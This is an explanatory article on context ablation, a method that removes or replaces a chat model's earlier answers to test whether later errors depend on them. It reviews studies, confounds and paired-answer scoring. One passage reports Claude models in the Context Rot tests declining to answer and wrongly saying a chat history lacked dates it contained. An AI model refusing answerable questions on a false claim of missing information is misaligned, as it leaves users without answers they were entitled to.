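# Context ablation: testing whether a language model's errors depend on its own earlier answers

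## How a chat model comes to read its own earlier answers

Context ablation tests whether a chat model's errors depend on its own earlier answers in a conversation. A chat model is a large language model, a neural network that generates text piece by piece, trained to respond to a user's messages. An experimenter has the model answer the same message twice, once with the earlier conversation and once with part or all of it removed, and compares the results. If an error disappears when that text is removed, the text may have caused it.

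Here, a turn is one message from the user or the assistant (the model). The history is every message before the one the model is answering, and the assistant history is the model's part of it. The target answer is the answer under study. The model generates it with the whole history in the full-context condition, and with some or all of the history removed or replaced in an ablated condition.

### The conversation as a list of messages

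A chat model keeps no memory between one answer and the next. The application in which the user types stores the transcript and sends it again with every new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so each request has to contain the full conversation. The conversation is a list of entries, each with the role "user" or "assistant". To continue it, the developer appends the model's reply and then the user's next message. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless".

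Both companies now also offer to store the conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. This changes little for the model. When a developer links a request to an earlier response, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens (words or fragments of words) as input. Some OpenAI models can receive the reasoning they generated before earlier answers, so a model's "own earlier answers" may include text that the user never saw.

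The role labels do not guarantee who wrote a message. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that developers can write their own. Context ablation relies on this freedom. An experimenter can delete an assistant message or replace it with a sentence the model never generated, and the model will process the edited list as it would any other.

Software then joins the list into one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each message begins and which role it has. The network uses this sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system draws one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. An answer is therefore a draw from a probability distribution that depends on everything in the list.

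Let U stand for the user's messages, including the one that now awaits an answer, A for the assistant's earlier messages, and Y for the target answer. U also includes the system message, if there is one: standing instructions that the developer places at the top. In the full-context condition,

Y ~ p( · | U, A),

which means that Y is a draw from the model's distribution over answers given U and A. If Y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, its probability is

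p(Y | U, A) = p(y₁ | U, A) × p(y₂ | U, A, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | U, A, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The notation leaves out the order of the messages, which alternate in the real list. If the experimenter removes the assistant history, Y comes from p( · | U) instead. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) uses nearly the same symbols and expresses the suspicion behind much of this research as an inequality, meant to hold on average over many cases:

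p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U).

The inequality means that the model would be right more often without its own earlier answers. The mechanism does not require this. Earlier answers also contain drafts and results that the user later asks about, and for those requests the model should be right more often with its earlier answers.

### Why one error might lead to another

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in enormous amounts of existing text, and good predictions take the preceding text into account. A worksheet full of arithmetic slips, for example, is more likely to continue with another slip than a clean one is. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) hypothesizes that, because of this training, errors in a model's history make further errors more probable, an effect it calls self-conditioning. The paper also reports that models that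 reason at length before answering are much less prone to it. Models also pick up patterns from their context with no change to their weights. A few examples of a format are often enough for a model to keep to it, and a mistaken assumption could pass from one answer to the next in the same way.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real conversation. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a technique for plotting complex data in two dimensions, and some turns later asked for t-SNE instead. With its earlier answer in the history, the model copied a setting from the UMAP code (the Jaccard metric, a way of measuring distance) into the t-SNE code, where it was a bug. With that answer removed, the model wrote correct code. This is a carried-over error, one that repeats or builds on a mistake or a choice in an earlier answer. A single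 example picked as an illustration doesn't show how common such errors are.

Before chat models, researchers on text generation discussed this worry as "exposure bias". Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, describes it as a mismatch between training, where the model predicts each word after genuine text, and use, where it has to continue its own text. If that text contains kinds of mistakes that were absent from the training data, errors should accumulate. The evidence for this was thin. Schmidt complained that nobody had separated exposure bias from a model's general quality. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports an experiment in which a model continued four sorts of opening text, including shuffled words and random ones. The continuations did not show the growing distortion that the theory predicts. However, the model was small by present standards, and the authors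 judged the samples by eye.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) reported better evidence in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 wrongly answered that it is not, and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, which is false. When asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 answered correctly. Across three sets of 500 questions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of the false claims in its own explanations when each was presented alone in a new session, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models were generating falsehoods to stay consistent with an answer they had already given. The test is close to a context ablation within a single answer, but it also changes the task. Checking whether 13 is a factor is arguably easier than explaining why a number is not prime, regardless of what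 came before.

### Other explanations of a late error

When a model gives a wrong answer in the eighth turn of a conversation that already contains a mistake, the error could have causes other than that mistake. The question may be hard for that model, so that it would have failed in the first turn too. The text may have grown long, and accuracy can fall with length regardless of content, which is why Sinha and colleagues treat length as the alternative to their own hypothesis. The user may not yet have supplied a fact required for the answer. The error may also be chance, since the same prompt can produce a right answer on one draw and a wrong one on the next.

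The difficulty of questions is especially easy to mistake for the influence of earlier answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all questions are easy and a model gets them wrong 10% of the time, while the other half are hard and it gets them wrong 70% of the time. The model answers every question twice, in separate sessions, so its first answer cannot affect its second. The second answer will be wrong 62.5% of the time after a wrong first answer and 25% of the time after a right one. Errors are two and a half times as likely after an error because a question the model got wrong the first time is probably a hard one.

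Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, faced this problem when measuring how errors cluster within single long answers. Some topics are so obscure to a model that nearly every claim it makes about them is unsupported, which would create clusters by itself, so Chakrabarti looked at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. In these answers, an unsupported claim was between 1.08 and 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size. The restriction removes the most obscure topics, but neighbouring claims may still involve the same obscure detail, so the ratio alone does not show that one error caused the next.

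When a model repeats an error, the first occurrence did not necessarily cause the later one. If a model has learned a wrong date for a battle, it may give that date in the second turn and again in the eighth, and it might well have given it in the eighth even without the second. The transcript looks the same whether the model copied the date or produced it afresh. To tell which happened, one has to remove the first occurrence and see whether the model still makes the error in the later turn.

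### Instructions given whole and in pieces

Much of the current interest in the subject dates from May 2025, when *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models do a task when they receive it all at once and bit by bit. ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, later named it one of its Outstanding Papers.

One of their tasks is a school math problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? The answer is five hours, because he gains 12 an hour. In the FULL condition, the model gets the whole problem in one message. For the other conditions, the researchers split the problem into five short pieces, or "shards": the question of when Jay will be ready, his preparation for a snowball fight with his sister, his rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60, and the melting.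 In CONCAT, the model gets all the pieces in one message, as bullet points. In SHARDED, it gets at most one piece per turn and replies after each, while a second language model plays the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation.

A model could go wrong in SHARDED by answering before it learns about the melting. Its answer will be three hours, and that answer will still be in the history when the last piece comes.

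Laban and colleagues ran 15 models on about 600 instructions from six tasks, ten times per condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solving arithmetic word problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents with citations. Every model did worse in SHARDED than in FULL, by 39% on average. This is a relative drop, calculated by dividing each model's SHARDED score by its FULL score on each task and averaging the ratios. The models kept between 50.5% and 66.1% of their FULL performance. The scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models at the time, show how much the tasks differed.

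| Task (scores from 0 to 100) | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Word problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

CONCAT checks whether the rewording itself lowered scores. If cutting a problem into pieces had lost information or made it harder to understand, CONCAT scores would have dropped too, but they averaged 95.1% of FULL. They were this close partly because the researchers had already discarded any instruction whose CONCAT score fell below 80% of its FULL score. Even so, rewording cannot account for a fall of 39%. The scoring rule also favoured SHARDED. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version that a model got credit for the best of its several attempts there,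 but had only a single attempt in the other conditions. The fall persists in newer models. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and again found losses, which varied considerably with the task and the model.

Laban and colleagues partly blame the models' own earlier answers. In the programming and word-problem tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points when the model first offered a complete solution in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. They suggest that premature solutions contain guesses about missing details, which the model then fails to drop when the user supplies the facts. That is plausible, but the experiment did not set when the models answered, and the problems that lead to early guesses may also be harder.

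Comparing FULL with SHARDED cannot show whether a model's errors depend on its own earlier answers, because the comparison changes both U and A. In FULL, the user gives a complete instruction and there is no assistant history. In SHARDED, the context includes the model's earlier answers, but the user's information also arrives in fragments, in an order that depends on the conversation, with the decisive fact perhaps several messages back. A model could fail to piece the fragments together even if every earlier answer were blank. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) similarly attributes the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean.

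Two side experiments by Laban and colleagues narrow down the possible causes a little. In a translation task, where each turn added two sentences to a German document, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse in SHARDED than in FULL, so a history with several turns and the model's own answers is not harmful in itself. In the other experiment, called RECAP, a final user message restated all the pieces after an ordinary SHARDED conversation. The model then had everything in one message, much as in CONCAT, yet GPT-4o averaged 76.6 over four tasks against 90.9 in CONCAT, and GPT-4o-mini 66.5 against 84.4. Something in the preceding conversation evidently still lowered their scores by 14 to 18 points. It could have been the assistant's answers, the user's scattered messages or the added length. To separate these, an experimenter has to keep U as it is and change only A, as Li and colleagues later did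 with the same tasks.

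## How the paired answers are generated

An experimenter starts from a finished conversation and picks the user message whose answer will be the target. They build two message lists that end in that message, one with the full context and one ablated, so that only the assistant history differs. The model answers each list in a separate session, with the same model version, system message and generation settings. The experimenter scores both answers by the same rule, ideally without knowing which list produced which, and repeats the procedure over many conversations.

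The choice of target message limits what removing context can reveal. Huang and colleagues test every user message from the second onwards in 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges, so some of their targets depend heavily on what came before and others hardly at all. Li and colleagues score only the last answer, because in their tasks the user has not given all the facts until then. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 801 medical, financial and legal questions that make sense alone and adds one to four lead-in questions before each, so the model can attempt the target question even with nothing before it.

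The settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, and the maximum answer length. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick the most probable token each time, though two runs can still differ. Huang and colleagues used each model's recommended settings, which made the choice of tokens more random.

Problems with a known answer can be scored by a mechanical rule. In their math experiment, Huang and colleagues took the last bold text in the answer as the result, or the last number if nothing was bold, and had another model check that this was the intended answer. The check is useful because a rule can favour one condition even when it is applied identically to both. A model that sees its earlier results in bold may keep bolding them, while a model that doesn't see them may use no bold and end on a sentence with some other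 number, which the rule would wrongly take as the result.

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the two answers, in shuffled order, and choose the better one or declare a tie. GPT-5 also read the conversation, including the earlier answers whose influence was being tested, so they repeated the judging with only the user's messages from the conversation. These preferences don't measure how often the model makes errors, since a judge can prefer one of two correct answers.

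### One conversation under eight conditions

In the first message (U₁) of an invented conversation about a concert, the user says that a hall has 12 rows of 18 seats and asks how many people it holds. The model answers 206 (A₁) instead of the correct 216. In U₂ the user says that tickets cost £5 and asks how much a full house would bring in. The model carries over its error and answers £1,030 (A₂). In U₃ the user adds that the hall costs £400 to rent and asks for the profit from a full house. The right answer is £680, but a model that subtracts the rent from A₂ will answer £630.

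| Condition | Message list | Does the error depend on … |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | U₁, "206 seats", U₂, "£1,030", U₃ | (the baseline for the others) |
| Assistant-omitted | U₁, "Acknowledged", U₂, "Acknowledged", U₃ | the model's own part of the history? |
| Last exchange only | U₂, "£1,030", U₃ | anything before the latest exchange? |
| One-sentence summaries | U₁, "The assistant counted 206 seats", U₂, "The assistant put the takings at £1,030", U₃ | the full wording of the earlier answers? |
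| Everything deleted | U₃ | the conversation at all? |
| Filler | U₁, irrelevant text as long as A₁, U₂, irrelevant text as long as A₂, U₃ | the content of the answers, beyond their length? |
| Corrected history | U₁, "216 seats", U₂, "£1,080", U₃ | the mistakes in the answers? |
| One answer replaced | U₁, "Acknowledged", U₂, "£1,030", U₃ | the first answer in particular? |

Deleting all the earlier messages removes U₁ and U₂, so the model has no seat count or ticket price and cannot work out the profit. A wrong answer shows only that the question can't be answered without the conversation. The assistant-omitted list keeps every fact the user supplied, so a difference between its answer and the full-context answer suggests that the model's own messages had an effect.

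In this example, keeping the last exchange or the summaries leaves the wrong £1,030 in the context. If the model still answers £630 under those conditions, its earlier answers may well be the cause. Huang and colleagues asked each model they tested to summarise the earlier answers, and such a summary can repeat a mistake or happen to omit it.

For filler, Huang and colleagues used random Wikipedia passages, or random Python code when the suspected error was in code. Li and colleagues repeated the word "Acknowledged" until the filler had as many words as the original. Both placeholders and filler can have side effects, because a model may react to odd text attributed to it.

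The right answers for a corrected history can be written by hand or computed. Chen and colleagues wrote them by hand for 100 finance conversations, using search engines. Sinha and colleagues chose a task in which the model looks up numbers attached to words and keeps a running total, so a program can compute the answers. This let them write histories with any share of errors, including none, in the same format.

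Correcting the history barely changes its length or subject, so it is the most direct test of whether the mistakes matter. But correct answers also help the model. If it reads £1,080, it only has to subtract 400, whereas under the assistant-omitted condition it has to do the whole calculation. So even if the model makes fewer errors with the corrected history than with the original, removing the earlier answers might not reduce its errors.

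### The estimated quantity and the four outcomes

For one conversation, let e(full) be the probability that the target answer is wrong given the whole history, and e(ablated) the same probability given the edited list. The effect of the text that the experimenter removed is

effect = e(full) − e(ablated).

A positive value means that the text made an error more likely. A context ablation estimates the average of this difference over many conversations. Li and colleagues instead subtract the score with the original history from the score with placeholders, which also works for tasks with partial credit. They average these differences separately for each of their 30 combinations of model and task, so that combinations with more conversations do not get more weight.

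With three conditions, an experimenter can split the effect of the whole conversation into the assistant's part and the user's:

e(full) − e(deleted) = [e(full) − e(omitted)] + [e(omitted) − e(deleted)].

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model is wrong 30% of the time with full context, 20% with the assistant's earlier answers omitted, and 90% with the whole history deleted. The history as a whole lowers the error rate by 60 percentage points, but the assistant's earlier answers raise it by 10. An experimenter who compared only full context with no history would conclude that the history helps and miss the errors that the earlier answers add.

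The probabilities themselves are out of sight. The experimenter sees pairs of answers, each right or wrong, and sorts them into four outcomes. Here are 200 invented pairs:

| | Right without the earlier answers | Wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the earlier answers | 110 both right | 20 harmed |
| Wrong with the earlier answers | 30 rescued | 40 both wrong |

The error rate is 35% with the earlier answers (70 of 200) and 30% without them (60 of 200). Pairs with two right or two wrong answers cancel out, so the estimated effect is the number of rescued cases minus the number of harmed ones, divided by the number of pairs. This gives (30 − 20) / 200, or 5 percentage points.

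Ten rescued cases and no harmed ones would give the same 5 points, but in the table, removing the earlier answers turns a right answer wrong in 20 conversations. The two results would mean quite different things in practice, which is a reason to report both counts as well as the difference. An experimenter who starts only from wrong answers cannot find a harmed case, so any change in correctness will be an improvement. A single rescued case also proves little, because if a model gets a question wrong half the time whatever the history, one pair in four will look like a rescue by chance.

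### Choices that change what the comparison measures

Many experiments use logged answers, written by whichever model took part in the original conversation. Chen and colleagues call a history static if it was prepared in advance and dynamic if the tested model generates it during the conversation. Huang and colleagues used static histories in their main experiment. Qwen3-4B, for instance, read answers that GPT-4 models had given to users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Such an experiment shows how a model handles answers under the assistant's name, but not whether its errors depend on its *own* answers. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with each model's own answers in the history, the ranking of full context and assistant-omitted reversed for two of the four models.

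Preparing the history in advance still has the advantage that every model faces the same test cases, which isn't true when each model supplies its own mistakes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat failed tool calls, uses one fixed mistake per case for this reason. Larger models make rarer and harder mistakes, so if each model's own mistakes were used, differences in difficulty would distort a comparison of model sizes. Fixed mistakes work well for comparing how easily an error misleads different models, but a test of whether a model's own errors lead it to make more has to use the model's own errors.

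After editing an early answer, the experimenter can either keep the answers between it and the target or regenerate them too. Suppose the experimenter replaces "206 seats" with "Acknowledged" and regenerates only the target answer. The history still contains £1,030, so the model will probably still answer £630, and the first mistake will seem not to have mattered. If the model also answers U₂ again, it has to count the seats itself. It may get 216 this time, and then both later answers will be right. Regenerating only the target measures the direct influence of the edited answer, with the later answers held fixed. Rolling regeneration, which redoes every answer after the edit, also captures the influence that passes through those later answers.

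Li and colleagues use rolling regeneration when they replace one answer at a time, a procedure they call Turn Surgery. Its drawback is that every regenerated answer is a new draw, which could differ from the recorded one by luck. For some conversations they therefore added an unedited replay, in which they kept the original answer and regenerated everything after it. They then calculated

net effect = score after the edited replay − score after the unedited replay.

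When placeholders replace all the earlier answers, the choice between the two methods makes no difference, because a placeholder would replace any regenerated answer before the model could read it.

Replaying the user's messages as recorded keeps U identical in both lists, but it can also leave a message responding to an answer that is no longer there. In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens with questions about a text passage. They took 100 conversations between people, replaced the human answers with a question-answering model's, and found that 23% of the recorded questions became invalid. In one conversation, a person asked for the first song by the band Frenzal Rhomb, learned that it was "Punch in the Face", and then asked, "How did it fare?" The model had failed to find the song, so "it" referred to nothing. Of the invalid questions,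 44% had lost their reference in this way, 39% no longer fitted the conversation, and 17% now had a different correct answer. Li, Gao and colleagues wrote software to put the missing names back, but it found only 72% of the invalid questions.

A simulated user, like the one Laban and colleagues used, avoids out-of-date messages because it responds to what the tested model has just written. The two conditions then differ in U as well as in A, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the model's answers and the user's reactions to them. This is closer to real use, where someone might notice the 206 and correct it. Li and colleagues replay recorded messages, and they state that the effects they measure exclude any change in what the user would have said.

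### Checking for a clean start

Removing text from the message list works only if the model has no other access to it. Some chat applications save facts about a user and insert them into later conversations, so the experimenter has to switch this memory off. Each condition also needs a new session that doesn't link to an earlier response stored on the model provider's server, because such a link can add the old messages back to the model's input.

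Hidden reasoning is easier to overlook, because the software may drop it from the history once an answer is complete. If the original conversation kept the reasoning and the rebuilt list does not, even the full-context condition lacks it. The experimenter can make sure both conditions lack the reasoning by regenerating the full-context answer from the rebuilt list instead of reusing the recorded one.

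A limit on answer length can by itself create a difference between the conditions. Huang and colleagues allowed Qwen3-4B 1,024 tokens with its reasoning switched on and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 32,768, and their judge noted Qwen answers that broke off in mid-sentence. If the full history leads to longer answers, a tight limit will cut off more of them in that condition, and a truncated answer may count as an error. A limit on the number of actions can have a similar effect. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, gave agents (models that act through software tools) 24 steps to continue a task. Between 60% and 80% of the runs used every step, depending on how the history had been edited. Counting the runs that hit the limit in each condition would reveal such an imbalance.

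An agent's actions can also have effects outside the conversation. If it has entered a wrong value in a database, deleting the message about it doesn't remove the value. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore restored the stored data along with the history before every run. In a check on 200 saved states, the restored copies always ended identically to an uninterrupted run. Restoring the data matters because a mismatch with the history can lower accuracy. When they rewrote the history to say that the agent had entered the right value, while the stored value was still wrong, the model that took over got 44% of the next few entries right, compared with 50% with the original history.

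### Earlier versions of the comparison

Researchers were editing conversation histories well before ChatGPT. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) trained small dialogue models and then altered the history in ten ways, such as dropping messages, reversing their order or shuffling the words. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives the recorded reply a lower probability, and found that most of the alterations barely changed it. In conversational question answering, where a system answers a series of linked questions about a passage, most systems kept the latest turns. In *Attentive History Selection for Conversational Question Answering*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2019) objected that 35.4% of the questions in one sample changed the topic and 5.6% returned to an earlier one, and they trained a model to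 weight turns by their usefulness.

Other researchers tested the same system with the correct earlier answers and with its own. In *Do not let the history haunt you*, Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020) found that a score for word overlap with the right answer fell from 76.0 to 71.6 out of 100 when the system received its own answers. *MT-Eval* (2024) made the same comparison with chat models, which did significantly better with correct histories when they had to recall earlier instructions or refine a text.

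Rückert, Sunkara and colleagues (2022) reported the largest gap, in *A Unified Approach to Entity-Centric Context Tracking in Social Conversations*. Their model identifies which person or place each expression refers to and keeps a record of these people and places as the conversation proceeds. At five turns, it identified 76.2% correctly when it received a correct record of the earlier turns and 52.1% when it received its own record, a difference of 24 points. After that, the gap stayed at around 20 points. However, they had trained the model only on correct records, and the record was all it could read of the earlier conversation, so it could not recover from a mistake by rereading the conversation, whereas a chat model can still read the user's messages.

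## What else changes when the history is removed

Replacing the earlier answers with placeholders removes the model's mistakes from the context, along with everything else in those answers, including correct results the model may need and a style it might have copied. It also moves the user's messages closer together, and sometimes the experimenter adds something as well. If the target answer improves, any of these changes could be the reason.

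In one conversation that Huang and colleagues tested with Qwen3, a user asked how to call a Python function that sits inside another function, and the model answered with a tutorial of about 500 words. The user then wrote, "Reflect on your response". With the tutorial in the history, the model wrote another tutorial in the same style, which the judging model scored 3 out of 10. When a placeholder replaced the tutorial, the model wrote something closer to a reflection, which scored 7. Huang and colleagues conclude that the style of the old answer had overridden the new request. That may be right, but replacing the tutorial also made the context about 500 words shorter and left the model with no tutorial to reflect on, and the model had received an extra instruction, so it is hard to tell which difference changed the answer.

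### An instruction that only one condition receives

The extra instruction is part of a system message that Huang and colleagues put at the top of every assistant-omitted list. The message explains that "[Response provided]" stands for an earlier answer and that those turns are over. It ends, "Focus only on answering the user's most recent message." The full-context list has no such message.

That last sentence could improve answers by itself. The most common fault that Huang and colleagues found in full-context answers was that the model stuck to the content or style of an earlier answer instead of following the newest request. A developer might well write the same sentence to prevent this without deleting anything. In other tasks the sentence could do harm. In one of their math problems, the last user message gives only the price of a plank, and the model needs the five messages before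 it to work out the answer. The instruction could therefore make removing the history look better or worse than it is.

Small additions of this kind can have large effects. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. When they added a note specifying which character separated the examples, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by 14.2 points. The placement of instructions also matters. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules to follow, either in the system message or in the user's message. With 160 rules, the system message worked better for two models and worse for two others, and placement made at least as much difference as text format.

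The missing control is the same instruction with the history left in. Only the last sentence can be copied unchanged, because a full history has no placeholders to explain. Ideally an experimenter would run all four combinations of history and instruction. Here are invented error rates for such a test:

| | No instruction | "Focus only on …" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers present | 35% | 29% |
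| Placeholders | 33% | 27% |

Errors fall by 8 percentage points between the top left cell and the bottom right one. The instruction accounts for 6 of those points and the removal for 2, but an experimenter who compares only these two cells may credit the removal with all 8. In real results, the two effects may not simply add. If the instruction helps more when the earlier answers are present, the effect of the removal differs between the columns, so all four numbers are worth reporting.

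Li and colleagues don't describe adding any instruction with their "Acknowledged" placeholders, which avoids the problem. But their models then received a series of one-word answers with no explanation.

### Messages that refer to a missing answer

Whether a model needs its earlier answers depends on the request. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort every user message after the first in the real conversations they studied. It classed 36.4% as new requests that make sense alone, such as describing a film that Christopher Nolan never made. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on something earlier ("Can the opening be a bit more inviting?"), and 33.1% referred to something earlier without giving concrete feedback.

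Removing the model's earlier answer can change the task, even when the user's feedback is concrete. If the feedback is about the opening, a model that cannot see it can still write a new one from the user's original request, but it is then writing from scratch instead of revising. That alone may make its answer better or worse, whether or not the old opening contained a mistake.

Messages without concrete feedback are harder. In one conversation, a user supplied a text, asked for citations and references, and then wrote, "The second one is not working." Without its earlier answer, the model can infer from the user's request that "the second one" is probably a reference, but it cannot know which. It can ask, or guess and offer a replacement, which might even be the reference the user just rejected. From a bad answer here, the experimenter can conclude only that the model lacked information,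 not whether its earlier answers cause errors.

From the same message, the model can also infer that the removed answer gave at least two references and that one of them failed. Other messages reveal more. One user testing a genetic algorithm reported that the program now kept only 2 individuals instead of 10, and that it kept 8 after the next repair. These symptoms would stay in the history even if the model's code were deleted. Another user told the model that its chart code was wrong and pasted in the correct way to write it. With its old code in the history, GPT-5.2 corrected the function names but kept import paths it had made up. With placeholders instead, it wrote the right paths. Both conditions included the user's correction, so the comparison shows the effect of the old code after the user had corrected some of the errors.

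In the worst case, the user repeats the model's mistake. Suppose the user in the concert conversation had written, "Tickets cost £5. How much will 206 people bring in?" The assistant-omitted list would still contain the wrong number. The model might then make the same error in both conditions, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that its earlier answer had no influence, when the mistake had reached the later answer through the user's message. In the earlier notation, the user wrote part of U in response to A, so an answer drawn from p( · | U) still depends on A.

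Before generating any target answers, an experimenter can have annotators mark which requests need a removed answer and which user messages repeat something from one. The experimenter can then report the results for these groups separately. The experimenter can also supply the missing fact, for example by replacing a broken reference in the user's message with what it refers to. This edit has to be made in both conditions, because a note given only to the ablated model would be another added instruction.

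### Length and position

Removing answers shortens the context, and there is evidence that length alone can lower accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split ordinary problems into the facts and the question and put irrelevant text between them. In a separate test, they asked the models to copy out the facts and the question word for word. On problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B copied both perfectly in 970 of 1,000 cases when the input was 30,000 tokens long. Its accuracy on the same problems still fell by 24.2%, so it was worse at using the facts even though it could find them.

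The irrelevant text in that test consisted of essays, which might distract a model, so Du and colleagues also tried blank spaces. At 30,000 spaces, Llama and a second small model, Mistral-7B, still lost at least 7% on every task. Even with the facts right next to the question, the loss reached 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, so it cannot come only from the distance between facts and question. Finally, the researchers masked the irrelevant tokens, so the model could not read them, although they still took up positions in the sequence. With 3,750 masked tokens, a length that a chat can easily reach, Llama's score on MMLU dropped from 62.8 to 51.5.

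Larger models were less affected. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school math problems and 1 point on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 improved on the math. An experimenter therefore can't apply one model's length correction to another.

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. In one test, which resembles a context ablation, the researchers asked 306 questions about chat histories that averaged 113,000 tokens, then asked them again with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of two events, although it did. Besides being longer, the full histories sometimes contained passages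 that looked relevant but were not, and the model had to search for the right ones.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that length is the main problem. It reports on five small open models that had to retrieve a fact from a text. With neutral filler, four of them stayed between 97% and 100% accuracy up to 4,000 tokens, and one of these did so up to 32,000. But a few sentences that contradicted the fact removed most of the accuracy. The paper also objects to masking as a test of length. At 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did no harm.

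This weakens the masking result of Du and colleagues, but not their result with blank spaces. Du and colleagues also measured a harder task, solving a problem with a fact rather than just looking it up, and the models they tested could still copy the facts almost perfectly. The distinction between length and competition is useful for context ablation because an earlier wrong answer competes with the facts. That competition is part of what the experimenter wants to measure, after ruling out the effect of length.

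A longer context may also shorten the reasoning that some models do before they answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on average, and that longer text shortened it by 50%. Adding earlier chat turns had a similar effect. In a test with 30 olympiad-level problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones. So a model might do better without its earlier answers simply because it reasons for longer. Counting the reasoning tokens in each condition would show whether this is happening.

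### What filler controls

Filler lets an experimenter split the effect of the earlier answers in two:

e(full) − e(omitted) = [e(full) − e(filler)] + [e(filler) − e(omitted)].

The first bracket compares the real answers with irrelevant filler of the same length. The second compares that filler with a short placeholder, so it estimates the effect of length. Li and colleagues found almost no difference between short and long placeholders in their conversations, which suggests that length mattered little there. Filler also preserves the number of turns and the distance between the user's messages, but it does not restore any information that the task needs.

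Replacing the earlier answers with unrelated text can itself change how the model behaves. When Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2, the model in one case apologised to the user for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text". A model that treats its history as a malfunction may ignore all of it or become unusually careful, and neither reaction shows how it would treat an ordinary long history.

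A placeholder made of one repeated word avoids introducing unrelated subjects but creates a regular pattern, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Hong and colleagues asked models to copy long runs of a single word with one different word among them. The Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the text at around 500 to 750 words, and at 5,000 words Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed to take a break and might go to the beach. This shows that repetitive text can lead a model to behave unusually, but not that repeated placeholders cause errors, because copying such text is a stranger task than reading past it.

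The kind of filler can also change the result. All 18 models in *Context Rot* were better at finding a fact among shuffled sentences than in the same text in its original order. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) compared four kinds of filler, including Korean prose, English translations and meaningless symbols. Some models were sensitive to the kind of filler, and English text hurt their performance most when there were 100 options. Testing at least two kinds of filler can show whether the conclusion depends on the choice. Real answers from an unrelated conversation could be one of them, since they look like something the model might have written.

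Length is also easy to match badly. Li and colleagues matched the number of words, counting each stretch of text between spaces as one word. A line of code without spaces therefore counts as one word, though it may contain a dozen or more tokens. When they checked the histories of one model, Qwen3-14B, the token counts differed substantially. Matching characters is also inexact. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) padded prompts to the same number of characters, but the longest and shortest still differed by a median of 4.1% in tokens. The safest way is to count tokens with the tested model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

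### Errors, style and format

A corrected history, like the error-free histories Sinha and colleagues used, tests whether the mistakes themselves affect the target answer. If correcting them doesn't improve that answer, something else in the earlier answers may still be making it worse.

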